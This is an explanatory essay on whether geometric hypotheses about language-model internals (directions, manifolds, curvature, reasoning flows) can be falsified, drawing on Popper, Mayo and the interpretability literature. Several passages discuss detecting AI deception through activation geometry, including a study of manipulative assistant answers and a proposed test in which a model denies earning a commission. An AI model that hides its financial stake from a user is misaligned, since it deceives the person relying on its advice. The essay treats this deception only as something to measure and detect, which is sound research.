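# Testing geometric hypotheses about how large language models think

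## What a geometric hypothesis says and what it means to refute one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. It does billions of intermediate calculations to produce these probabilities. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks, often treat the results of those calculations as coordinates. The list of numbers that the network computes at one place for one input is called an *activation*, and they treat it as a point in a space of many dimensions. The activations of many inputs form a cloud of points, and the distances, angles and perhaps shape of that cloud are the model's *representation geometry*. A *geometric hypothesis* is a claim about the model's cognition stated in these terms, such as that the model represents the sentiment of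 a review as a direction or the days of the week as a circle.

According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), there is no accepted theory of how language models organise meaning, and the rival proposals include directions, curved surfaces, hierarchies and "frames" (ordered sets of vectors). With so many proposals, it matters whether an experiment could show any of them to be wrong.

### How text becomes geometry

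The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In a model of moderate size the list has about four thousand entries. A stack of layers then revises it. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small network called the MLP, which works on each token separately. (Karayalçin et al. (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, describe the same division of labour in models that process images.) Neither part overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to the running list, so *CircuitSteer* (2026) can write the whole update in one line:

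$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the activation that enters layer $l$, and $F_l$ is everything the attention and the MLP of that layer compute. (The formula doesn't show that attention also uses the activations of other tokens.) Researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. A sentence of twenty tokens in a model of 32 layers yields 640 residual-stream activations, one per token per layer, so anyone who talks about "the model's representation" of something has to say which activations they mean.

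A toy model with three numbers per activation is enough to show what a direction is. Suppose that the activations of positive reviews average (1, 4, 3) and those of negative reviews average (−2, 4, −1). The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives the direction $d$ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Now a new review arrives with activation $h$ = (2, 1, 2). Its projection on the direction is

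$$h \cdot d = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0 + 2 \times 0.8 = 2.8$$

The positive average projects to 3.0 and the negative average to −2.0, so a cut halfway between them, at 0.5, classifies the new review as positive. The direction and the cut together make a *probe*, a simple predictor trained to read a *feature* (some property of the input, here sentiment) off activations. The projection keeps only an activation's position along the direction, so (2, 100, 2) also projects to 2.8, although it is far from $h$. The claim that sentiment is a direction does not concern that difference.

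*Steering* adds a multiple of the same direction $d$ to the activation while the model runs, whereas the probe only reads the activation. The remaining layers then compute from the altered activation. Adding $2d$ turns $h$ into (3.2, 1, 3.6) and raises its projection to 4.8. Steering vectors are often computed as the difference between two group averages, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, and the resulting direction depends on the choice of groups, token positions and scaling.

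Several directions together span a *subspace*, a flat region such as a plane through the origin. A *manifold* is a smooth curve or surface, possibly bent, on which a set of activations lies. The two descriptions need not conflict. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional manifold, because a single angle locates any point on it, but it lies in a two-dimensional plane, and two linear projections are enough to recover the angle. The interpretability company Goodfire, which argues for curved geometry, concedes in a note to *The World Inside Neural Networks* that "linear" has several reasonable definitions, some of which allow curves.

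### Three hypotheses, from sharp to vague

The most specific geometric hypotheses name one feature, one model and one layer, for example that truthfulness is a direction at layer 14 of a particular model. Goodfire's recipe for finding this direction is to average the activations of several true statements and subtract the average for similar but false ones. The example is one instance of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent all features (the strong form) or some features (the weak form) as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that only the version about one specific feature is falsifiable, and that it contains two separate claims. The formation claim is that the feature can be read from the activation, and the use claim is that the model's later computation relies on it. If true and false statements on a new subject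 have overlapping projections onto the direction, it does not carry truthfulness in general. The use claim is probably false if shifting the projection doesn't change the model's answers.

A hypothesis about curves is looser. Goodfire lists findings that language models place the days of the week and the months on loops and the years of history on smooth curves. It suggests that January and December turn up in similar contexts because they are close in time, so a network under pressure to model text efficiently ends up with a cyclic arrangement. Goodfire illustrates why the curve matters with a small model trained to predict images of a car in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car form a curve. Moving an activation along the curve slides the car smoothly over the hill, while moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve produces garbled images or makes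 the car jump. The example has a single variable of interest, the car's position, which is known in advance. Researchers don't have such a variable for most of what a language model represents.

Taken literally, "related concepts lie on a curve" is always true, because a smooth curve exists through any finite set of points. The seven days of the week lie on one in every model, including an untrained one. The hypothesis becomes testable when the researcher adds a more specific prediction, such as that the days follow calendar order around a loop. Seven points can be arranged around a loop in 360 orders, ignoring starting point and direction, and only one of these is the calendar order, so the prediction would very likely fail if the order were random.

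The vaguest of the three comes from informal online discussion of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. This latent-manifold hypothesis supposes that the points inside a language model cluster into manifolds joined by smooth bridges, and that the model moves along these surfaces as it writes. On this view, hallucinations occur when the model enters regions with few points, social biases are sharp peaks and artificial valleys, and sudden new abilities are bridges between regions that used to be separate. For misalignment, the hypothesis is that bad behaviour that survives further training may correlate with misshapen regions, namely disconnected pieces of surface, "semantic dead-zones" and highly curved patches where the model encodes information about itself. The proposer named some tools for measuring these features (including a notion of curvature for graphs),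 released experimental code, and invited readers to help prove the idea nonsense.

The invitation is hard to take up because the hypothesis sets no threshold for too much curvature. It also lists so many kinds of defect that a search through any misbehaving model would very likely find one. A well-behaved model full of sharp bends would not count against the hypothesis either, since the bends only "may" correlate with trouble.

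### What it takes to refute a claim

The philosopher Karl Popper met this situation in Vienna in 1919. Popper (1962) recalls in *Conjectures and Refutations* that followers of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain any case by feelings of inferiority. They could say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it needs to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime, and that a man who risks his life to save the child needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. No behaviour could have contradicted the theory, and Popper came to see its constant confirmation as a weakness. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, could have been refuted by observation. It implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced, and astronomers could check this during an eclipse. If the displacement had definitely been absent, the theory would have been refuted.

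Popper concluded from this that a scientific theory must be *falsifiable*, meaning incompatible with some possible observations, and that the more observations it rules out, the better. Confirmations count only when they come from risky predictions, and researchers have to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. Testability comes in degrees, so we can say that the claim about truthfulness at layer 14 is more testable than the claim about curves. Popper thought untestable ideas could still have value, because nearly all scientific theories began as something like myths and became testable later. The latent-manifold hypothesis is still at that early stage, which is a reason to work on it but not to believe it.

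Even a sharp prediction can fail without clearly refuting the hypothesis behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces this difficulty, known as the Duhem–Quine problem, to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, and its extension to all knowledge to the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A hypothesis implies an observation only together with side assumptions about instruments, background conditions and much else. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions must be wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. Suppose that a researcher predicts a weekday loop at layer 8 and finds a shapeless cloud. The model may have no loop. But the prompts may have varied in something besides the weekday, layer 8 may have been too early, or the method that reduced four thousand dimensions to two for plotting may have destroyed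 the loop.

Blaming a side assumption is sometimes right. When Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but that failed, and the orbit was explained only later, by general relativity. They had no rule for telling in advance which case they were in, but both times they proposed a planet they could look for. Someone who responds to a failed test by saying that the loop is at layer 20 instead can meet that standard, if layer 20 is then checked on fresh data. Saying that the loop exists in a form that current methods miss does not meet it. Popper called this kind of response a conventionalist stratagem, because it saves the theory by weakening its claims.

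A hypothesis can also pass a test too easily. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, credits Popper with the word "severity" but holds that he never worked the idea out adequately. In Mayo's version, a hypothesis passes a severe test only if the data agree with it and it would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. Mayo's earlier book, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), uses the label "bad evidence, no test" for results from a method that was practically certain to find agreement whether or not the hypothesis was true.

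Suppose a probe is trained on a thousand statements, half of them true, each with an activation of four thousand numbers. With more dimensions than examples, some direction will almost certainly separate the true statements from the false ones perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Perfect accuracy on those statements is therefore no evidence that the activations encode truth. Scoring the probe on statements it wasn't trained on fixes this, as long as nobody tampers with the held-out set. Mayo describes a cancer-prediction model at Duke University whose developers, according to a whistleblower, had kept only the samples that fitted best and removed more than half. When outside researchers kept training and test data separate, the model's predictions were no better than chance. Even a high score on an untampered held-out set is inconclusive, because a flexible enough probe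 can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activation, as *Undercurrent* (2026) notes in its review of probing.

Mayo also warns against treating a hypothesis as well supported just because it beats one rival. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and fits "90% of swans are white", but it hardly shows that the figure is 90%. This mistake is easy to make with geometric claims. If the points for the seven weekdays are scattered, a circle may fit them far better than a straight line does, even though they don't form a circle.

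Not everyone accepts severity as a measure of evidence. In the article, Mayo responds to Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who hold that once the data are in, the strength of the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the data. On that view, a loop found in the first layer inspected can carry the same weight as an identical loop found after searching thirty layers. Mayo objects that a long search has a high chance of producing a good fit even when there is nothing to find. Her objection is relevant to this field whichever side is right about the statistics, because researchers choose the layer, the tokens and the projection, and can choose again if they don't like the result.

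### Intuition and hypothesis in interpretability

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field had relied on intuition where it needed hypotheses that could fail. Their opening example is geometric. A bell curve in one dimension has most of its mass near the centre, and so, roughly, does the two-dimensional version, which looks like a hill. In high dimensions, nearly all the mass lies in a thin shell, so it is wrong to picture a cloud of activations as a hill. With four thousand independent coordinates of unit variance, for example, typical points lie about 63 units from the centre and hardly any lie near it.

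Their case studies were saliency maps and the interpretation of single neurons. Saliency maps colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. When other researchers replaced all of a network's trained parameters with random ones, many of these methods produced nearly the same maps as before, often resembling the output of a plain edge detector. The maps had looked convincing because people find edges important. In the single-neuron work, one well-known study found a "sentiment neuron" in a network trained to predict text, but removing it had little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. A neuron is one coordinate axis of the activation space, so this was also a geometric hypothesis. Removing the neuron refuted the use claim but not the formation claim.

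Leavitt and Morcos then rewrote a sample hypothesis in stages. The first version, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network), cannot be refuted because "foundation" has no definite meaning. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" can be refuted, but finding some proves little unless we know how many would appear by chance. The next version predicts that removing such neurons lowers accuracy. The strongest predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. They set this geometric hypothesis against a rival one, that the network relies on features spread across many neurons, in which case removing directions that line up with no single neuron should do more damage. Leavitt and Morcos are perhaps too dismissive of claims that something merely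 exists, since some of these claims, such as a prediction made beforehand that there is a loop in calendar order, could turn out to be wrong.

Researchers have since accepted the principle in theory, but practice lags behind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that seeks causal explanations of what networks compute. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, judge that causal methods come closer to the 2020 standard than earlier ones did, with hypotheses that range "from weakly to moderately falsifiable". They report that intervening on a supposed feature often changes several behaviours at once, works on some inputs but fails on similar ones, and leaves several candidate features equally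 plausible as the cause. They cite a case involving sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A "refusal" feature found on text in chat format failed to carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

They also grade four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none earns a clear yes on all three. They rate probing as reproducible but give it a "maybe" on the other two criteria. These grades are judgments in a position paper, made without a scoring procedure, and another panel might well grade differently.

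Lee and colleagues observe that a geometric argument is "only as predictive as the quantity it commits to". The angle between two subspaces, the number of dimensions that a set of activations occupies and the distance between two concepts each give a different prediction about where a model will fail. Even a definite quantity may not distinguish between explanations, because the same failure can follow when activations collapse into fewer dimensions and when a whole manifold shifts. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) also calls for numerical thresholds set before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly reword a failed claim into a weaker one that passes. "The days of the week form a circle" specifies neither a quantity nor a threshold, so it needs more detail before it can rule out any result.

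## Writing the claim so that it can fail

The usual wording of the linear representation hypothesis leaves open whether it covers all features or only some. A single experiment could refute the claim about all features, but none could refute the claim about some. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes the two. The strong form covers all the features a network uses, or at least the vast majority, and the weak form covers "some or many" of them.

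### All features or some features

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* restates the strong form without Smith's qualifier "vast majority", so a single feature that a network uses but doesn't represent as a direction would refute it. There are several candidates, including the weekday loops. Smith's wording is harder to refute, because a "vast majority" needs a total and nobody knows how to count features. Smith imagines a network that handles circles, triangles and squares in red, blue and green. The network may have six directions, one for each colour and each shape, but a sparse autoencoder with spare capacity could learn nine, one for each combination.

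Smith also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can follow a rule without containing anything that represents it. A chess program may move its knights correctly because of many small heuristics, none of which is the rule about knights. This counts against the strong form only if the rule is a "feature". Defining a feature as something with its own direction would avoid the objection, but it would also make the strong form true by definition, so experiments could not test it.

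The weak form says only that some features are directions, so no counterexample can refute it. Whenever a feature turns out not to be a direction, a defender can answer, in the survey's words, "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" Smith regards the weak form as well supported. Read literally, it is settled, because one good example is enough to prove it. But it doesn't specify which features are directions, and that question is still open.

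This matters because researchers do more with the hypothesis than summarise past results. The survey counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and a large share of them treat the hypothesis as a reason to use linear tools such as probes and steering vectors. But finding a direction for sentiment gives no reason to expect one for deceit. The mathematical arguments for linearity don't give one either, because they cover only the last layer, and experimenters mostly find the clearest directions in middle layers. *How failure to falsify in high-volume science contributes to the replication crisis* describes a similar problem in clinical neuroscience, where researchers published quickly, seldom tried to refute anything, and ended up with a large and imprecise literature.

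### What the claim has to specify

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* turns the claim about one specific feature into a formal definition. The researcher fixes a model $M$, a place $l$ in it (a layer, and usually a token position), a feature $f$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs to evaluate it on. The feature needs a rule that gives its true value $y_f(x)$ for every input $x$. It also needs a loss $\ell_f$, which measures how wrong a prediction is, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest average loss that still counts as success. The formation claim is then

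$$\exists\, W, b:\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ell_f\left(W\,\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)+b,\; y_f(x)\right)\right]\le\varepsilon$$

The claim is that some matrix $W$ and offset $b$ predict the feature from the model's activations at $l$ with an average loss of at most $\varepsilon$ over inputs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. The prediction for each input is $W$ times the activation, plus $b$, and the loss compares this prediction with the feature's true value.

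For truthfulness at layer 14, $W$ is a single row of numbers that gives the direction, and $b$ sets the threshold. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the average loss is the share of mistakes, so $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 means that a linear probe gets 95% of the statements right. If the best probe gets 80% right on fresh statements from $\mathcal{D}$, the claim is false. A failed probe rules out only one choice of $W$ and $b$, whereas the claim is false only if no choice works. But linear probes are easy to fit in practice, so a failure with plenty of training data is good evidence that no better probe exists.

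The claim can still be trivial if the tolerance is too high. If 90% of the statements in $\mathcal{D}$ are true, a probe with $W = 0$ that always answers "true" is wrong 10% of the time, so it meets any tolerance of 0.1 or more without using the activation. A researcher therefore has to choose a tolerance well below that error rate.

For the use claim, the researcher also has to specify the intervention and the change in output that should follow. This half of the definition sets no minimum size for that change, so the researcher has to add one. Without it, a shift that changes 3% of the answers and one that changes 90% could both pass.

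If a formation claim fails, this shows only that the feature can't be read off linearly. The information may still be there in another form. The survey cites an experiment in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes.

A claim is incomplete until it names its evaluation data, because the choice of data can decide whether the claim passes. GloVe, a method from 2014, gives each word a fixed list of numbers. Researchers tested such lists on analogies of the form "man is to woman as king is to what?" They took the numbers for "woman", subtracted those for "man", added those for "king" and looked for the nearest word. If the relation between the sexes is a direction, the answer should be "queen". GloVe reportedly scored 75% on one set of analogies. On a larger set called BATS, which has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations,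 it scored below 30%. The method and the arithmetic were the same, so with any pass mark between the two scores, the claim "GloVe represents relations between words as directions" would have passed on the first set and failed on the second.

The claim also needs to define the feature precisely. One group of researchers studied gender through word pairs such as "king" and "queen", while another studied gender bias in whole sentences about nurses, and a result about one may not hold for the other. In a model trained on the board game Othello, the conclusion about linearity depended on whether the feature was defined as a disc's colour or as which player it belonged to.

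### What a significance test can add

Some researchers test linearity with significance tests, but these evaluate a statistical hypothesis rather than a scientific one. *Scientific Hypothesis-Testing Strengthens Neuroscience Research* (Alger, 2020) defines a scientific hypothesis as a proposed explanation whose predictions must be true if the explanation is true, so we reject it if they are false. A statistical hypothesis is a formal statement about data, usually a null hypothesis that some effect is absent, and it doesn't have to explain anything.

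*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a test of whether embeddings line up with attributes such as gender, age and occupation. The null hypothesis was that attributes are paired with embeddings arbitrarily, which the researchers simulated by shuffling the pairs at random. The real pairs lined up better than the shuffled ones, but this doesn't show how well the attributes can be recovered from the embeddings.

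A probe can do significantly better than chance and still fall far short of the claim being tested. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 52% of 10,000 statements, half of which are true. Guessing would get 50% right on average, with a standard error of half a percentage point, so the result is four standard errors above chance and rejects the null hypothesis of guessing. But the probe is still wrong about 48% of the statements, so the same data refute a claim that it errs on at most 5%.

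Rejecting a null hypothesis shows that it describes the data badly, but the reason may have nothing to do with the hypothesis of interest. For example, the survey mentions a test that rejects the idea that embeddings follow a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. Embeddings can depart from a Gaussian in many ways without containing a meaningful direction. Failing to reject the null is equally weak evidence that the direction is missing, because the sample may have been too small.

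It is better to use the scientific claim itself as the null hypothesis. The researcher then tests whether the data are compatible with an error of at most 5%, and a significant result counts against the claim. With more data, a false claim is less likely to pass this test, whereas a null of "no effect" makes it easier for a claim to pass because of a trivial effect.

### The curvature hypothesis, rewritten

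In its strongest form, the curvature part of the latent-manifold hypothesis is that high-curvature regions cause misaligned behaviour. Most of the terms in this claim need to be more specific. "Curvature" could refer to a surface, to the path of activations from layer to layer, or to the path from token to token. "Misaligned" covers behaviour ranging from flattery to sabotage, and "high" needs a threshold.

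*Criterion C1 — Falsifiability*, part of an online guide to validating claims about neural networks, requires researchers to commit to a specific refuting result and a threshold before collecting data. In its worked example, the claim is that the MLP of layer 8 is a main cause of subject-verb agreement in the small model GPT-2. The researcher gives up this claim unless an intervention on the MLP beats a random-vector baseline by at least 0.10 in two out of three runs, on 200 held-out prompts. A companion page, *Construct Validity*, reduces the condition to a metric, a threshold and a dataset.

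*Curved Inference II* (Manson, 2025), the published work closest to the curvature hypothesis, already has some of this. Manson gave two small models conversations in which a user asks whether the assistant's earlier recommendation should be disclosed. The assistant's private thoughts, written into the prompt, ranged from honest to malicious. Manson collected 500 answers per model and had three other language models label each one for transparency and for whether it was explanatory, evasive or manipulative. Manson also computed a "surface area" for the path of the residual stream, which adds up the length of each step and a weighted measure of how sharply the path bends there. The surface area differed between the labels in a number of comparisons.

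The claim specifies the estimator, the models and the behaviour, but no result that would have counted against it. One comparison gave p = 0.555, which is no sign of an effect. When Manson kept only the answers on which all three labelling models agreed (201 of 500 for one model and 293 for the other), the p-value for a comparison of this kind fell to 0.048. Manson takes the change as proof that noisy labels had hidden a real pattern. That may be so, but if a null result means that the labels were noisy and a positive result means that the pattern is real, neither can count against the hypothesis. A p-value of 0.048 is also weak evidence when there are five prompt strategies and two models to test, because ten independent tests with no real effect would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time.

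A rewritten hypothesis also has to exclude rival explanations. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) reports that the path through the layers turns by an average of 0.71 to 0.83 radians on reasoning prompts, depending on the model, and by about 0.3 radians on prompts that vary only the wording. If deceiving someone is harder than being frank, that difficulty alone will make deceptive answers look more curved.

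Answer length is another possible explanation for a geometric result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) followed activations from token to token as models solved problems, and measured how direct each path was by dividing the distance from start to finish by the distance travelled. Harder problems gave less direct paths, but they also led to longer answers, and longer paths are less direct for purely mechanical reasons. Once the researchers subtracted what length alone predicted, the relationship reversed, and harder problems had *more* direct paths. A curvature result that ignores length could therefore have the wrong sign.

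A version of the claim that could fail might specify 50 scenarios in which the model's instructions mention that it earns a commission on a product it has recommended, and the user asks for a full explanation of any stake it has in the sale. The model answers each scenario 20 times. Two raters who can't see the activations mark the answers that deny the commission. The path is the sequence of residual-stream activations after layer 16 for the first 100 tokens of the answer. The estimator is mean Menger curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points, averaged along the path.

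> Across all scenarios, the four answers with the most curved paths in each scenario will contain denials at least 15 percentage points more often than the four with the least curved paths. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference is entirely below 15 points, the hypothesis is false.

Another researcher could defend different numbers, but has to choose them before the model writes its first answer. With the numbers chosen here, each group has 200 answers. If about 30% of the answers are denials, and the answers are treated as independent, the interval around the measured difference extends roughly 9 points either way. A measured difference of 3 points would refute the hypothesis. A difference of 10 points would leave it undecided, even though that difference would be significantly different from zero and many papers would report it as a success.

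Comparing within scenarios keeps the question the same for both groups, and cutting at 100 tokens removes differences in length. Difficulty may still differ, since a lie may take more work than the truth even in reply to the same question. To address this, a second set of scenarios could have the user invite the model to bluff as part of a game. If permitted bluffs bend the path as much as unprompted denials do, then curvature is associated with making things up rather than with misalignment, even if the main prediction came true.

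None of this tests the causal part of the claim. To test that, the researcher could pull each new activation part of the way back toward the straight line through the previous two, and compare the effect with that of random shifts of the same size. The prediction might be that straightening reduces denials by at least 10 points more than the random shifts do. The rewritten claim also drops the word "regions" because it measures paths, so the original proposer could fairly object that it tests a related idea instead of the original one. The proposer would then have to say how to measure a region.

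### Reasoning as a flow

*The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes the more ambitious hypothesis that a language model's reasoning is a smooth flow through representation space and that logic controls the flow's velocity. Evidence could refute only part of this theory.

The test held the logic fixed and changed the subject matter. GPT-5 wrote 30 abstract patterns of deduction, each 8 to 16 steps long, and then rewrote every pattern for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. In one pattern, the weather version starts from the premises that converging moisture brings thunderclouds and that thunderclouds bring heavy rain. The finance version starts from a certain ratio of earnings to interest making a firm creditworthy and the bank lending to creditworthy firms. Both then go through the same nine steps.

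Zhou and colleagues fed the texts to six models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They averaged the final-layer activations over the tokens of each step, which gives one point per step. The differences between successive points are the velocities, and three successive points give a Menger curvature. They then asked how similar two texts are if they share their logic, their topic or their language. These are the results for one model, Qwen3 0.6B, where 1 would be a perfect match:

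| | Same logic | Same topic | Same language | Same logic, steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Positions depend mostly on language, while velocity and curvature depend mostly on logic. The other five models show the same pattern. The prediction could have failed if curvature had been as similar between two weather texts with different logic as between a weather text and a finance text with the same logic. That would have been strong evidence against the idea that logic shapes the path. The velocity result is still weak. A similarity of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, so even steps with the same logic move in nearly perpendicular directions, and Zhou and colleagues set no threshold for how much similarity "control" requires.

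The claim of smoothness could not have failed, for the same reason that the weekdays always lie on some curve. The paper's appendix acknowledges that a rigorous test is impossible because text comes in discrete steps. The paper treats smoothness as an assumption that lets it discuss velocity, which is reasonable, but smoothness shouldn't be listed among the findings.

A model that responded only to the format and recurring words of the text could also produce similar curvatures across topics, and the experiment doesn't exclude this explanation. Zhou and colleagues reason that whatever two versions of a pattern have in common must come from the logic, since the words and topics differ. But the instructions to GPT-5 also required the same number of steps in the same order, each with its number in brackets. The examples keep cross-references such as "from [1] and [5]" in the same places in every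 version, and "if" and "then" recur at the same steps. Shuffling the steps doesn't separate the two explanations, because it scrambles these shared features along with the logic.

An experiment could separate the effect of logic from that of surface form by keeping the numbers, cross-references and sentence forms but replacing the conclusions with ones that don't follow. "From [1] and [5], thunderclouds develop" might become "From [1] and [5], the library closes". If the curvature similarity stayed near 0.5, the shared logic would not be producing it. If the hypothesis is right, removing the numbers and cross-references and varying the connectives, while keeping the deductions valid, should leave the similarity roughly unchanged.

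*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) criticises the flow analysis as largely theoretical and concerned with idealised logic rather than the messy text that models usually handle. "Largely theoretical" seems unfair, since the experiment used 2,430 texts, but the point about idealised logic is a good one. The models also only read arguments that GPT-5 had written. Zhou and colleagues say that they don't study generation and so can't relate their measures to whether a model gets answers right. In the terms of the linear representation hypothesis, they make a formation claim, and the experiment doesn't test whether a model uses the curvature to reason.

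### Local claims and general ones

One may object that claims like these are too small to matter, because people care more about whether language models show detectable signs of deception than about commissions at layer 16 of one model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* acknowledges that validating one feature at a time could go on forever, and that developers keep replacing the models while the work is under way, so findings may not carry over to the new ones.

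But a general claim can be as definite as a local one if the researcher lists the features, layers and models it covers and predicts how many will pass. The researcher then tests a random sample. For example, a researcher might claim that at least 90% of the features on a published list are linear, with data and a tolerance specified for each. If the claim is true, at least 27 of 30 randomly drawn features should pass on average, and the chance that 22 or fewer pass is below 1%. We would therefore reject the claim if 22 or fewer passed. A list also makes Smith's "vast majority" testable, because it supplies the total that the strong form lacks.

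Researchers making a general claim can also specify in advance where it should fail. The survey highlights work by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who found that models tend to represent a relation linearly when its members often appear together in the training text, as countries and their capitals do. They found no linear representation for companies and their chief executives, which appear together less often. This claim covers many relations and is easy to refute, since a few rare relations with clean linear structure, or common ones without it, would count against it.

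Sampling across cases is useful because it often narrows a claim. Gjølbye and colleagues compared models trained for reasoning with matched ordinary models on 500 problems in each of three domains. In competitive programming, after the correction for length, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was +0.41 in the reasoning models and −0.04 in the others. In mathematics the figures were +0.05 and −0.11. On logic puzzles about whether a formula can be satisfied, they were nearly the same, at +0.26 and +0.24. If the researchers had tested only programming, they could have claimed that reasoning training changes the shape of a model's path in general, but the results from the other two domains limit the clear effect to programming.

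The flow paper would benefit from the same treatment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their results point to a "possibly universal" law, based on six fairly small models from two families and 30 patterns that a single model generated. A claim about, say, 90% of deduction patterns in a logic textbook, in a listed set of larger models, would be narrower, and others could test it.

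## Deciding which geometric properties belong to the model

A geometric claim can specify the layer, data and threshold and still describe only an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Two networks can give the same output for every input while the angles and distances among their activations differ. If two features are perpendicular in the first network and 45 degrees apart in the second, the right angle can't be necessary for what the networks compute. A researcher who predicts a right angle therefore has to say which changes of coordinates should not affect whether the prediction holds.

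### The same outputs from different coordinates

Suppose that activations consist of two numbers and that the next layer reads them with the weights $w$ = (2, 3). The activation $h$ = (4, 5) then gives 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. Now apply to every activation the linear map that sends (1, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 1). As a matrix, this is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $h$ becomes $h' = Ah$ = (9, 5). The old weights would now give a wrong answer, but the weights $w'$ = (2, 1) give 2 × 9 + 1 × 5 = 23 again. The general rule is $w' = (A^{-1})^\top w$, which for this map means subtracting the first weight from the second. Then $w' \cdot h' = w \cdot h$ for every activation, so every output stays the same.

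Angles change. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) were perpendicular, and their images are 45 degrees apart. Relative distances change too. The point (0, 1) was closer to the origin than (1.2, 0), but it moves to (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41, while (1.2, 0) stays where it was. But points on a straight line are still on a straight line, and activations that filled the plane still fill it.

Real networks have this freedom wherever one matrix multiplication directly follows another, since $A$ can be multiplied into the first matrix and its inverse into the second. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports that inserting invertible maps into trained networks distorted nearest neighbours and cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) but left the predictions unchanged.

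Whether training removes the freedom depends on the model. Some recommender systems score an item for a user by the dot product of two learned vectors. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) showed that in some of these models, you can stretch a coordinate in all the user vectors and shrink it in all the item vectors without changing any score, so the cosine between two items is arbitrary. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replied that the problem disappears if training forces every vector to have length one. Both papers are right about the models they discuss, so we have to check each part of a transformer separately.

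### Where a transformer has this freedom

Each layer's attention consists of several units called heads. A head computes a *query* vector for the current token and a *key* vector for each token it can look at, and the dot product of query and key determines how much information moves between the two tokens. The queries and keys affect the model only through this dot product, so transforming all of a head's queries by any invertible matrix, and all its keys by the matching inverse, does not change the model's outputs.

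Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. This rules out most of the transformations. What remains, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out, is that each pair of coordinates can have its own rotation and its own scale factor. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that the reduced set, together with reordering the heads, is complete. (The vectors that carry the information itself, called values, keep the full freedom.)

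The separate scale factors alone make angles meaningless here. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0), each made of two coordinate pairs, are perpendicular. Tripling the first pair in every key and dividing it by three in every query leaves all attention scores unchanged, but the keys become (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1, 0), and the angle between them is now 37 degrees, with a cosine of 0.8.

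This can have practical consequences. A method called KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity to one another. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that it works, but they point out that two networks with identical outputs could discard different tokens. They also show how to repair the measure by comparing the attention scores that two keys produce for the queries that actually occur. The distance between the keys is then the average squared change in score when one replaces the other, which is the same in every version of the network.

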